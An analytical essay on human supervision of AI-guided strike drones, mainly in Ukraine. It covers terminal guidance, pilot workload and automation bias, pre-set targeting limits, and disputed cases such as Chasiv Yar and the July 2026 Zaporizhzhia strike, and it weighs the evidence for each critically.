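An attack can hit its chosen target and still be a wrong strike. In Kabul in 2021, a missile hit the car that observers had chosen and killed ten civilians. That strike would count as a success in a table of success rates. Terminal guidance makes a weapon more likely to hit whatever the person marked, even when the person chose the wrong target.

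### Bumblebee

Bumblebee is a small one-way quadcopter from a venture backed by Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. A pilot can point it at a target, lose contact with the drone, and still score a hit despite heavy jamming, according to Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones* (2026). The article summarises the work of C. J. Chivers of The New York Times, who spent 18 months reporting from Ukrainian front lines, test ranges and workshops.

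DroneXL (2026), a trade site for drone pilots, attributes Bumblebee's hit rate of over 70% to a sales pamphlet that Chivers obtained, although its opening summary presents the figure as if it had been measured in combat. Ukrainian units had flown more than 1,000 combat missions with Bumblebee by spring 2025, enough to test the claim, but DroneXL describes individual successes and gives no tally. Even a hit doesn't always stop the target. In one of the cases it describes, from April 2025, a Bumblebee struck a Russian armoured vehicle fitted with anti-drone protection, and the vehicle kept moving until a second Bumblebee stopped it. At a 70% hit rate, a target that needs two hits takes 2.9 drones on average.

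According to Newser, developers and soldiers also told the Times that the new AI-guided weapons in general, not just Bumblebee, were brittle, short on battery life and often less precise than a skilled human pilot. This is compatible with Bondar's success rates. The software reaches the target more often than a good pilot, who can choose the exact spot to hit when the picture is clear but often loses the picture before the drone arrives.

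Bumblebee's engineers told Ukrainians that a person must designate each target. The software also helps the pilot find targets, by highlighting soldiers, bunkers and vehicles before he has noticed them. In *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»*, a report for the Ukrainian service of Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, Martyshchenko quotes an enthusiastic user of such software, who says that you may not even see the target while the AI detects it from a kilometre away and puts a square on it. This is excellent for effectiveness, but when a pilot confirms a square around something he can't make out, his choice is no more reliable than the recognition software that drew the square.

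The requirement to mark a target may not last either. X-Drone, a Ukrainian company, has developed quadcopters that can attack soldiers with or without a human in the loop. Pilots can abort attacks the software selects, but if communications fail, the drones could find and attack targets on their own. Chivers could not establish whether this was already happening. *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026) reports President Volodymyr Zelenskyy's warning that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027.

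### Between approval and impact

Developers have tried to let pilots mark targets from further away, because a drone that locks on before it enters a jammed area does not need its pilot once inside. According to DroneXL, early versions of Underdog, a Ukrainian guidance module, could take over for the last 400 metres of flight, and by summer 2025 a newer version could do so for the last 2,000. Bondar puts the average range of automatic target recognition in combat at about one kilometre.

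Each extension lengthens the time between the human decision and the explosion. The table is based on a drone flying at 60 kilometres an hour and a person walking at five. The last column also uses an invented rate of one person entering the danger area every ten minutes on average. The rate would be far higher on a market street than along a tree line.

| Distance at which the pilot marks the target | Time until impact | How far a person can walk | Chance that somebody arrives |
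|---|---|---|---|
| 400 metres | 24 seconds | 33 metres | 4% |
| 1 kilometre | 1 minute | 83 metres | 10% |
| 2 kilometres | 2 minutes | 167 metres | 18% |

At longer range, the pilot has to decide earlier and with less information, because the target appears smaller on the screen. Through the same lens, a truck two kilometres away takes up one twenty-fifth of the screen area it would at 400 metres. When approving the attack, the pilot may be unable to see a red cross on the truck's side or tell a rifle from a shovel, even if these details would be obvious thirty seconds before impact.

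Much of this is harmless if the link works and the pilot is still watching and hasn't moved on to the next job. The pilot can then see the family come out of the house and call off the attack, which nobody can do without a link.

Surrender poses the same problem. Bondar opens her study with a captured Russian soldier who said he had seen only drones on the battlefield, and no Ukrainian soldiers until he surrendered. When a soldier in his position raises his hands, the gesture may be visible only through the camera of the drone flying at him. A pilot who is watching can recognise it and turn the drone away, but software that tracks a human figure will keep tracking him unless somebody has designed it to do otherwise.

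No one knows how often any of this happens. Bondar's figures don't include such cases, the ministry's test used a vehicle, and a one-way drone that has lost its link may leave no record of its last seconds.

Terminal guidance removes a protection when it replaces a pilot who could have swerved away in the last second. It doesn't when it replaces artillery, because a gunner can't recall a shell and a shell in flight has no camera. For a soldier under fire, a drone that locks onto one vehicle may well be an improvement on a barrage against the whole road.

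### What a bomber could keep

A one-way drone that loses its link must finish the attack unsupervised or probably destroy itself without hitting a target. A bomber drone can return to base, so its pilot could mark the target, let the software fly the approach, and still be able to abort until the weapon is released. If the link failed before release, the drone would abandon the attack.

The software is valuable because it finishes attacks that jamming would have stopped. But nobody can call off an attack that it finishes without contact with the operator. Requiring a human veto in those cases would therefore give up the higher success rate.

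Besides jamming, Bondar attributes failures to the difficulty of flying by hand with video that can arrive two or three seconds late, to hills and buildings that block the signal, and to targets that move. Software can help with the flying and with moving targets while the pilot is still connected. It has to continue alone only when the signal is jammed or blocked. Bondar doesn't say how much of the improvement comes from addressing each cause, which is the most important figure for a bomber.

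Suppose that half of the rise from 15% to 75% comes from attacks completed without contact. A bomber that required contact until release would succeed 45% of the time and need 2.2 attempts per success instead of 1.3. With aircraft losses of about $670 per sortie, keeping the veto would add roughly $600 to the cost of each successful attack, as long as the interrupted bombers return as reliably as the others. An army could afford that, but the delay may matter more, since a rocket launcher that escapes the first bomber can fire on a town before the second arrives. A commander might reasonably want the attack to continue without contact against a launcher in an empty field, but never against a truck in a village.

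The figure of one half is a guess. The ministry could measure it, but it would have to repeat the September test with bomber drones under jamming, once with drones that continue when they lose contact and once with drones that turn back.

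## One person supervises several bombers

Lasar's Group, a Ukrainian heavy-bomber unit, uses software for the long flight and a pilot for the strike. This is nearly the reverse of terminal guidance, in which software controls the last minute or two of an attack. Euromaidan Press reports that the group's targets can lie 35 to 60 kilometres from the launch site, more than 25 minutes away in each direction. A mass raid would ordinarily need one pilot per drone. With route-planning software, one pilot can handle up to five bombers, connecting to each for a few minutes to line up its strike.

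A pilot who stays with one bomber for the whole trip spends about 55 minutes on it, perhaps five of which require judgment. Five such flights take 275 minutes of pilot time, or 25 if software flies the rest of each trip. A person still decides on each weapon release, so these raids remain human-in-the-loop missions.

When one pilot supervises several bombers, the total number of people needed falls by less than the number of pilots. Lasar's Group has 1,300 service members, and 90 to 100 crews prepare drones each night, according to its commanders in Censor.NET's *Lasar's Group*. The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare* reports that even the smallest drones can take up to six people to control and maintain. If each drone needs six people, including a pilot, five drones need 30 people with separate pilots and 26 with a shared pilot, a saving of 13%. That may still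 matter a lot, since skilled pilots are hard to replace. But Yevhen Lesin of the Nemesis bomber unit warned in the Euromaidan Press article against autonomy for its own sake, saying that automated launch from ground robots, for example, requires more people.

In Pasika, another Ukrainian system, drones fly to a set area and circle until the operator tells them to strike targets the operator has identified, according to The Straits Times. Swarmer, a Ukrainian company, has put one operator in charge of a scout and two bombers. The operator finds a target with the scout, and the bombers then attack it automatically, which is essentially terminal guidance for more than one aircraft. In both systems, a person still picks the target. Magyar Hírlap's *A háború jövője egyetlen katona kezében lesz* (2025), which relays Business Insider's reporting, found no confirmed case of a large, fully autonomous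 swarm operating without significant human supervision.

### How many bombers one pilot can handle

Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, gave a name to the number of robots that one person can operate at once. The usual formula for fan-out, applied to drones, is:

drones per operator = (time a drone can fly unattended ÷ time it needs attention) + 1

If each bomber flies alone for 50 minutes in transit and each strike needs five minutes of the pilot's attention, one pilot could supervise 11 bombers. While one bomber is in transit, the pilot has time to give ten others five minutes each.

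The limit of 11 bombers depends heavily on the assumption that each strike takes five minutes of the pilot's time. If each strike takes ten minutes, the limit falls to six bombers, and at 12.5 minutes it falls to five, the number that Lasar's Group uses. The formula also gives only an upper limit, and it applies to identical drones that don't depend on one another. A pilot with 11 bombers would be busy for all 55 minutes of every cycle, and each aircraft would have to reach its target at exactly the right moment.

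In practice, some drones arrive early and others late, so they form a queue. The table comes from a standard queueing model in which flight times average 50 minutes and strike times average five minutes, with both varying at random.

| Bombers per pilot | Share of time the pilot is busy | Average wait for the pilot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | None |
| 5 | 44% | 2.3 minutes |
| 8 | 66% | 5.5 minutes |
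| 11 | 84% | 10.7 minutes |

With 11 bombers, the average bomber waits more than twice as long as its strike takes, although the pilot still has idle moments when no bomber needs attention. Waits may be shorter in practice, because real flights probably vary less than those in the model and a unit can schedule them. They can also be longer when bombers reach their targets together; if five do, the last one waits 20 minutes.

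Hard cases lengthen the queue. Suppose a pilot finds a van where the briefing promised a truck and needs 15 minutes to settle the matter. With five evenly spaced bombers, the next one arrives after 11 minutes and waits four, and the pilot soon catches up. With 11 bombers, the pilot has no spare time, so every later drone arrives when the pilot is ten minutes behind. The pilot can then catch up only by deciding faster or sending aircraft home. Software can't take over many of these cases. Cummings, How and colleagues point out in *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control* that automated planners are faster than people but can be brittle when something unexpected happens.

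Vehicles also wait because operators lose track of what is going on and fail to notice that a vehicle needs them. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, found that this was the largest cause of waiting in their simulation of several independent drones. Vehicles also waited in queues and while the operator got reoriented after switching. Counting all these waits cut the predicted number of vehicles per operator by up to 67%. A cut of that size would reduce the limit of 11 to between three and four bombers. The simulation wasn't of bombing raids, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that five per pilot is already ambitious.

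Donmez, Nehme and Cummings (2010) found in *Modeling Workload Impact in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* that vehicles waited longer for attention when their operator was busy more of the time. Each added drone therefore gives the operator more work and slows their response to the others.

### Approval and veto

In the arrangements described so far, the drone drops no bomb unless the pilot acts. An army that wants each person to supervise more drones can let the software choose targets and attack by default, leaving the supervisor only a veto. This arrangement is called "human on the loop", or "operator-supervised" in US policy. If the supervisor is watching another screen, the attack goes ahead, whereas a rule requiring approval would have prevented it.

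An invented example shows the size of the difference. Software proposes 100 targets, of which two are wrong. The supervisor has time to look at only half, catches 80% of the errors among those, and never refuses a correct target. The results on average are:

| Rule | Correct attacks | Wrong attacks | Wrong attacks per 100 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval, half checked | 49 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Veto, half checked | 98 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
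| Either rule, all checked | 98 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The veto rule doubles correct attacks and multiplies wrong ones by six. If the supervisor has time to check everything, the two rules give the same result. The choice therefore matters most when supervisors are overloaded, which is also when commanders will most want to use the veto.

Giving the supervisor only a veto doesn't solve the attention problem. Cummings and Mitchell also tested what they call management by exception, in which the automation proceeds unless the operator steps in. Operators still lost track of events, although this arrangement should shorten the queues. Their predicted capacity was 36% lower than in a model without waiting, which would reduce eleven bombers to seven. A bomber that needs approval can wait for the supervisor by circling for as long as its battery allows, or it can go home. With a veto, the supervisor has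 to keep up with the drone's schedule.

The best case for letting a person veto attacks instead of approving each one comes from air defence. *Human vs. Machine*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, describes Octopus, a Ukrainian interceptor designed to destroy incoming drones without a person approving each interception. It argues that when many drones attack at once, waiting for approval could lead to more deaths than letting the interceptor proceed under supervision. This is persuasive when the target is an uncrewed aircraft, but less so for a bomber, which usually attacks something on the ground, where bystanders may be close, and can often wait for another flight.

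*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) makes a broader argument for looser supervision. Many Western armies practise mission command, in which a commander states the purpose and limits of an operation and trusts subordinates to decide how to carry it out. The paper argues that people should likewise command increasingly autonomous robots instead of controlling them closely. But mission command depends on shared understanding and mutual trust, and the paper's answer on whether machines can meet several mission command principles is "Yes and No". For example, a lieutenant who finds a family beside the target can work out what the commander would have wanted, but a bomber's software may not recognise that the family's presence calls for a new decision.

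A veto also leaves poorer evidence than an approval, which records who authorized each release and when. After a wrongful strike under a veto system, the record may show only that the supervisor did not intervene. The supervisor may have agreed with the software, looked too late, or never looked. To tell which, investigators would need to know what was on the screen and whether the supervisor had opened that drone's video.

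The veto needs a working link as well. If jamming cuts it, the drone's lost-link behaviour determines whether the attack goes ahead unsupervised.

### Less time for each decision

The number of decisions can grow faster than the number of drones, because a bomber may carry several bombs and each release needs a new assessment. Suppose, for illustration, that a pilot's drones all need decisions within the same ten minutes, and that the pilot takes 15 seconds to reorient after each switch between drones.

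| What needs a decision | Decisions | Time for each | Left after reorientation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bomber, one bomb | 1 | 10 minutes | 9 minutes 45 seconds |
| Five bombers, one bomb each | 5 | 2 minutes | 1 minute 45 seconds |
| Five bombers, three bombs each | 15 | 40 seconds | 25 seconds |
| Twenty bombers, two bombs each | 40 | 15 seconds | None |

Twenty-five seconds may be enough to confirm a tank in an open field, but it is probably too little to notice that the people around a truck are unloading food. In the last row, the pilot can still press "yes" forty times but can't judge anything. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) includes adequate time and an informed choice in its account of meaningful human control. The last row doesn't meet that standard, even though a person approves every bomb.

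Sweden's defence minister has said that his country is hurrying to develop technology that would let one soldier direct up to 100 drones, according to Magyar Hírlap. If those drones were bombers on 50-minute flights, the fan-out formula would give the soldier 30 seconds per flight for each drone, assuming no queues or hard cases. One soldier could plausibly direct 100 drones to search an area, but 30 seconds each would be too little time to seriously judge 100 bombings.

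Software that finds targets adds to the workload. The Cipher Brief reports that Avengers, a Ukrainian AI platform, can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week from drone and camera feeds, and that people still validate the targets. It also asks when that validation becomes a fiction, which depends largely on how many people do it. At five minutes each, 12,000 checks take 1,000 hours, or a 40-hour week for 25 people. An army could find 25 analysts, and many of the 12,000 are presumably duplicates or things nobody plans to attack, but if only four people had to check them all, they would have 48 seconds for each.

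According to The Cipher Brief, rubber-stamping, or approval without real checking, has already occurred in Gaza, but the evidence is disputed. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) discusses Lavender, an Israeli system that helped generate targeting recommendations. The paper describes early reports that operators had only seconds to decide on Lavender's targets as "likely incorrect" and attributes the outcome to the level of confidence that commanders had chosen to accept. If this is right, slower checking by operators would not have corrected the main decision, which commanders had already made.

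### The Patriot shootings

Accidents involving Patriot, the US Army's air-defence missile system, were an early warning about human supervision of automated weapons. On the night of 22 March 2003, a Patriot missile destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait, killing the pilot and navigator. The battery had wrongly identified the aircraft as an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, according to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*. Patriots also shot down a US Navy F-18 early in the invasion of Iraq, killing its pilot, according to the Washington think tank CNAS (2017).

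In the Tornado case, the American crew fired on the software's recommendation, believing that a missile was coming to destroy their post, according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*. The inquiry found that the battery was operating "autonomously". FlightGlobal (2004) connects this mode to the state of the battery's communications equipment, so the word seems to mean that the crew was working apart from the wider network, with fewer people to ask, rather than that the software was firing by itself.

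The aircraft's friend-or-foe system, which should have identified it to the battery, had also failed. FlightGlobal reports a suspected power failure that the Tornado's crew could not detect because the equipment appeared to be working. Caplin (2004), then a junior defence minister, told Parliament that the misidentification was the immediate cause but that no single cause was to blame. Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Panavia Tornado GR Mk 4A ZG710, Sunday 23 March 2003* lists the inquiry's other contributory factors, including the criteria for classifying a missile, the rules of engagement, crew training, and the routing of aircraft.

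People had settled most of these things before the Tornado appeared on the radar. When it did, the crew had a label on a screen, rules that allowed them to fire in self-defence, and a strong reason not to wait. Horowitz and Kahn (2023) add in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* that established practice favoured the automated settings. An alert operator might have saved the Tornado, but these conditions made it easy for the crew to agree with the machine.

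A bomber pilot has two advantages over the Patriot crew. The camera shows the target itself, and a pilot in doubt can turn away without risking death. Overload weakens the first advantage, because a pilot with 15 seconds per target will tend to read the software's label instead of studying the picture, and will then know little more than the crew did.

### How well people catch the machine's mistakes

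Horowitz and Kahn tested how people respond to such labels in an experiment with 9,000 adults, about 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, they did ten rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had seven or ten seconds to answer. In most rounds they then received advice from what the researchers described as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right.

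Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. For AI advice, the predicted rate was 20% among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% among those with a moderate amount, and 16% among those with the most. This fits the idea that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology, although the differences are modest. People who got every practice round right changed their answer 18% of the time after AI advice, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right.

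The average participant got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, when guessing would give 2.5. Someone who is nearly guessing may have good reason to take advice, so changing an answer isn't necessarily a mistake. This makes the experiment better evidence of who defers to a machine than of who defers too much.

Kahn and colleagues repeated the task in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared them with 702 members of the original public sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main comparison included only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the right answer for themselves. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 20 of 516 trials (3.9%), and the public did so in 143 of 1,592 (9.0%).

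These percentages understate the danger because the totals appear to include rounds in which the AI was right. Kahn and colleagues also analyzed only the rounds in which it was wrong, adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores. In that analysis, cadets followed the AI's wrong suggestion about 8% of the time and the public about 18%. A bomber pilot who did as well as the cadets would still follow about one wrong suggestion in twelve.

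The study also reports that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%. Rates that high would be alarming for mission effectiveness, but the trial counts make them doubtful. The 236 cadets each did five easier rounds and received AI advice in about 44% of rounds, which gives roughly 519 trials, almost exactly the study's 516. The total therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with a cadet's first answer. A cadet who was right and kept the same answer after the AI agreed would then count as having rejected correct advice.

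Too much distrust of a machine can be as dangerous as too much trust, because people sometimes reject a machine that is right. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, and the crew overrode it under extreme stress.

Kahn and colleagues call their results the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. The cadets' training may explain why they did better than the public, but the study can't prove it, because the public took part in 2022, three years earlier, and got only 52% of practice answers right, compared with 77% for the cadets. Only 45% of the cadets contacted completed the survey. They were also students viewing one picture at a time, and they were not under fire.

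The experiment tested whether participants would wrongly follow bad advice, but it couldn't measure whether they would fail to act when the system raised no alarm. That is the largest gap for a supervisor with a veto, because a veto fails when the supervisor doesn't step in. Participants also gave their own answer before they saw the machine's, while a bomber pilot may see the software's label from the start. Both differences could make real supervisors perform worse than the cadets did.

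More accurate software won't necessarily make supervisors more careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of research in which people made more errors of this kind when automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. A supervisor who has seen the software identify 200 targets correctly has little reason to expect it to mistake a school bus for a target.

### Remedies for overload

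The Cipher Brief proposes limiting how many priority alerts one person can receive in a given time, showing the reasons and a confidence score with each recommendation, and auditing how often people overrule the machine. It offers no evidence that these measures work, though the experiments are relevant to some of them.

A cap on alerts has the most support from the research on workload, since busy operators keep their vehicles waiting longer. If a unit wants two minutes for each decision and a pilot who is busy no more than half the time, the cap is 15 decisions an hour. The unit must also specify what happens when a sixteenth decision comes up. The drone could bring its bomb home, which means abandoning the mission, or a second pilot could take over, which means having another pilot available. If the attack goes ahead without review, the cap has made matters worse, because without it an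 overloaded pilot would still have reviewed the attack.

The effect of stated confidence is less certain. In the experiments, the researchers described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in testing. Among Horowitz and Kahn's participants, the stronger description raised the rate of switching after AI advice by less than two percentage points. Cadets responded more clearly, changing their answers in 8.5% of cases with the stronger description and 4.6% with the weaker one, whether the adviser was an AI or a person. But the description was unrelated to accuracy, because the researchers had set the right and wrong answers at random. A confidence score can therefore help a supervisor only if about nine in ten targets marked 90% are correct, including in the weather and terrain where the drone is flying.

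Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that simplistic or demanding explanations may increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. A pilot with 25 seconds also has no time to read a paragraph of reasons.

The Cipher Brief would treat approval rates near 100% under heavy load as a warning. Such rates should prompt a closer look, but they prove little on their own. If the software is right 99% of the time, a perfect supervisor approves 99% of its suggestions, while one who approves everything without checking approves 100%. In a sample of 100 decisions, there is a 37% chance that the software made no mistakes and the two supervisors' records would be identical.

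A unit could learn more by planting known errors in training sessions. If a supervisor catches 40 of 50 planted errors, the catch rate is about 80%, however good the software is. Bomber crews could build these tests from the recordings their aircraft bring home, then run them with one drone, three and five to see where the catch rate starts to fall. This would give each pilot a drone limit based on better evidence than the fan-out formula.

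Kahn and colleagues also cite research favouring designs that make people check the machine's output independently. For example, the software might hide its label until the pilot has said what the camera shows. The experiments always used this order, so they can't show how much it helps. Hiding the label would also add several seconds to every decision, and a pilot with five bombers has that time only if the aircraft don't all arrive at once.

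## The drone picks targets within limits set before launch

A supervisor with a veto can stop an attack as long as the link works and the supervisor is watching. Commanders can also use the drone without a supervisor. Before launch, they set the area and time window in which it may attack, the kinds of object it may hit, the number of attacks it may make, and when it must abort. The software then picks each target without human approval or supervision.

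Suppose a commander sends a bomber to a wood 15 kilometres away, where scouts have reported rocket launchers. She may have considered the wood and the nearest village carefully, but she doesn't know which vehicle the bomber will attack 15 minutes later. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) concludes that she must assess in advance every strike the weapon could make, over the whole area and period, allowing for changes she could reasonably foresee. The ICRC thinks this is possible only under strict limits. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, puts the legal standard at "reasonable certainty" about the weapon's effects.

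People disagree about whether such limits amount to human control. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* argues that earlier human input cannot replace control while the weapon is in use, and that autonomous systems may have to work at human speed. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the UN expert group on these weapons, calls a weapon autonomous even when a person has set its target parameters. It also treats those parameters as one of the main ways to keep the weapon lawful.

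### Five limits

| Limit | Risk it reduces | What it costs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | Strikes on people and objects elsewhere | Targets that leave the area escape | The drone misjudges its position, or civilians enter the area |
| Time window | Strikes long after anyone checked the scene | A delayed drone must abandon its mission | The scene changes before the window closes |
| Target profile | Strikes on objects unlike the intended target | Disguised or unusual targets escape | Something harmless or friendly fits the profile |
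| Number of releases | Repetition of the same error | More flights for the same number of targets | Many drones make the same error once each |
| Conditions for stopping | Attacks that continue after something has gone wrong | Some sound missions end early | The software misses the condition, or a recall order can't get through |

The draft UN text includes all five in some form. The ICRC (2022) would also limit the situations in which these weapons may be used, for example to those where no civilians or civilian objects are present.

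A larger **area** contains more things that the software could mistake for a target. The next table uses two invented figures, a density of two harmless vehicles per square kilometre and a 1% chance that the software mistakes any given vehicle for a rocket launcher.

| Radius of the permitted area | Harmless vehicles inside | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 500 metres | 1.6 | 1.6% |
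| 1 kilometre | 6.3 | 6% |
| 2 kilometres | 25 | 22% |
| 7.5 kilometres | 353 | 97% |

The last row shows the area a launcher could reach at 30 kilometres an hour during the bomber's 15-minute flight. A small area therefore works well against a stationary target, but if the target is moving, the commander must either accept that it will often escape or draw the area so wide that it hardly restricts the drone.

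A short **time window** protects people less than it seems to. If someone walks into the danger area every ten minutes on average, and nobody has checked it since launch, there is a 78% chance that somebody has entered by the time the bomber arrives. That chance rises to 92% by the end of a ten-minute window. With a one-minute window it still reaches 80%, because most of the delay is the flight itself. The risk depends on the time since a person last checked the area, and a window that opens on arrival doesn't limit the time spent in flight.

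The target profile is the most important of these limits. *Target profiles* (2020), by the British disarmament group Article 36, develops the idea and calls for rules to ensure that users understand the systems they use. A profile can describe only what sensors detect, such as shape, heat or movement. That may be enough to identify a tank, which is a military object wherever it stands. A truck or a house becomes one when an army uses it for military purposes, and the ICRC considers generalised profiles poorly suited to the cues that reveal such use. A profile based on shape also can't show that a tank has been captured and now belongs to the other side.

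Article 36 and the ICRC would both prohibit target profiles that represent people. A soldier who has just surrendered may still fit such a profile. Article 36 would also prohibit systems that could change the conditions under which they apply force. The draft UN text would similarly bar a system from significantly changing its mission parameters without human intervention, including by learning in real time. Without such rules, the profile the drone uses when it releases a weapon might not be the one a commander approved at launch.

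A cap on the **number of releases** limits the damage from a single flight. If the bomber carries only one bomb, a software fault cannot lift the cap. If it carries three but may drop only one per flight, three releases take three flights. That raises the cost in aircraft losses from about $670 to about $2,000, using the earlier estimate per sortie, but it lets someone watch the first recording before the second flight. The cap does much less when a unit launches many aircraft together, because twenty bombers with one release each can make the same mistake twenty times in a night.

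**Conditions for stopping** are simple to apply when they depend only on battery level or elapsed time, because the drone doesn't have to interpret the scene. "Stop if civilians are present" is much harder, because it may depend on the same recognition software that picked the target. If that software has mistaken a bus for a launcher, it may well fail to detect the passengers. The draft UN text asks for timely deactivation "and/or" a mechanism by which the weapon destroys, deactivates or neutralises itself. On a literal reading, a drone with a timer and no radio would meet this requirement, even though nobody could call it off after launch.

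### Harpy and Libya

Israel's Harpy, a weapon of this kind in service since the 1990s, can find and attack radar transmitters whose positions were unknown at launch, according to TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*. A radar signal is a fairly unambiguous target profile. The ICRC reports that armed forces still typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians. Many of these weapons stay in a fixed position, and operators supervise almost all of them and can intervene. A bomber that searches inhabited areas for trucks by camera would depart from most of that practice.

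In 2021 a UN panel of experts on Libya reported that forces there had used weapons such as the Turkish Kargu-2 drone, which the panel described as programmed to attack without a data link to the operator. The panel did not establish that a drone in that mode had killed anyone. Later claims about the first autonomous killing often omit this report, which is reasonable if they mean the first proven case.

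### A test range in Sweden

The closest case to an autonomous bomber is a demonstration in January 2026. TechRadar reports that a small drone flew over a Swedish test range, found several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, flew to it and dropped an explosive. The drone was part of a programme at the arms maker BAE Systems Bofors, and Scaleout Systems, a company from Uppsala, supplied the software. People set the mission parameters and pressed a button to start. A pilot stood by but did not intervene.

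The drone kept its connection throughout the exercise. A person could presumably have stopped it, so the flight was closer to a supervised attack than to one with no human in the loop. The exercise also didn't test whether the drone could operate without a link, which is its main military promise.

The demonstration is fairly good evidence that software can select a target and bomb it, though the account seems to come largely from the companies involved, and BAE's release on the event does not mention the strike. The demonstration is almost worthless as evidence of reliability, because one success on a test range is compatible with a failure rate of 5% or 50%, and TechRadar does not mention any civilian vehicles that the drone had to avoid attacking.

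People must also decide before launch how the software should rank the targets its profile allows it to attack. If the ranking counts only military value, a command vehicle beside a farmhouse will come ahead of a truck in an empty field, though a person approving each target might well choose the truck.

### Ten drones near Chasiv Yar

Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, told New Scientist in 2026 that his aircraft had killed Russian soldiers two years earlier with no human direction. According to dev.ua's *In Ukraine, fully autonomous Terminator drones destroyed Russians*, ten quadcopters were to fly three to five kilometres in about ten minutes and then switch to a "Terminator mode", in which software would look for targets within a given radius. Niles's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* quotes him as saying that "everything it sees will be killed". If that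 is accurate, the operators had set an area but almost no target profile, so medics and surrendering soldiers would also have counted as targets.

The drones sent back no video and had no other link. Piloted drones later flew to the area and found "a couple of soldiers, one truck", according to a quote in Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026). Even if the account is true, it is weak evidence, because Chasiv Yar was heavily contested and something else could have killed the soldiers before the piloted drones arrived. If the ten drones caused all the damage, and one drone hit each soldier and one hit the truck, then three succeeded and nobody knows what the other seven did.

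Kokhanovskyy is the only source for the test, and he sells drones. Niles reports that Ukrainian military officials did not answer New Scientist's questions, and that officials at the same news conference said humans make the final decision. Gerald Mako of the Cambridge Central Asia Forum notes in Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) that Kyiv has not confirmed the test and probably won't. The OECD's *Autonomous AI Drones Cause Fatalities in Ukraine Combat Test*, an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, nevertheless calls it the "first confirmed instance" of AI systems killing people in combat, although nothing had confirmed it in the meantime. The test may have happened as Kokhanovskyy describes, but the evidence is weak.

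His company has not repeated the test. According to Tom's Hardware, one academic who spoke to New Scientist concluded that the test must have shown the military advantage of keeping humans in the loop. That is also a guess, although an army that had found a cheap way to clear a stretch of front would have had good reason to use it again.

### Zaporizhzhia, 6 July 2026

In the best-documented case, about six small Russian drones flew towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, 14 kilometres from the front line, on the evening of 6 July 2026. One hit the wall of an apartment building and exploded near people sheltering there, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*. It killed three civilians: Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student; Oleksiy Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpiy, 48. The regional administration first reported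 two dead and nine injured, including an eight-year-old boy, and said that the drone had struck the station's grounds, according to a report that night by the Ukrainian news site RegioNews.

Kramer (2026) interviewed Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and forensic investigators for the New York Times article *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*. They said operators programmed the drone to fly to that petrol station. Once it was close, they said, its software chose what to hit, most likely propane tanks.

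Their evidence varies in strength. The drones had cameras but no antennas, and none of the group was transmitting, which is good evidence that no pilot was flying them by radio. But this doesn't show that the software chose targets, because a drone can also fly to preset coordinates without a pilot. Investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers in the wreckage, a consumer product costing a few hundred dollars, and Nvidia confirmed the model from photographs. However, the drones used stored images of the terrain to stay on course, so the computers had a use whether or not they chose targets.

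The strongest evidence is the code in the module of the drone that struck the city. Ukrainian officials said the module was unencrypted and that experts could read in it which kinds of object the makers had trained the software to recognise and attack. Kateryna Bondar, who studied terminal guidance in Ukraine, called the strike the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. Only the officials' description of the code is public. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) notes that the wreckage of the fatal drone does not appear in the New York Times article. Reporters photographed modules from two other drones, which had not exploded.

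The drone very likely had no pilot, and its software could probably pick an object within the station. That it was aiming for the propane tanks is an inference, since it never reached them. As a party to the war, Ukraine has an interest in the story, and it could strengthen its case by letting outside experts examine the code.

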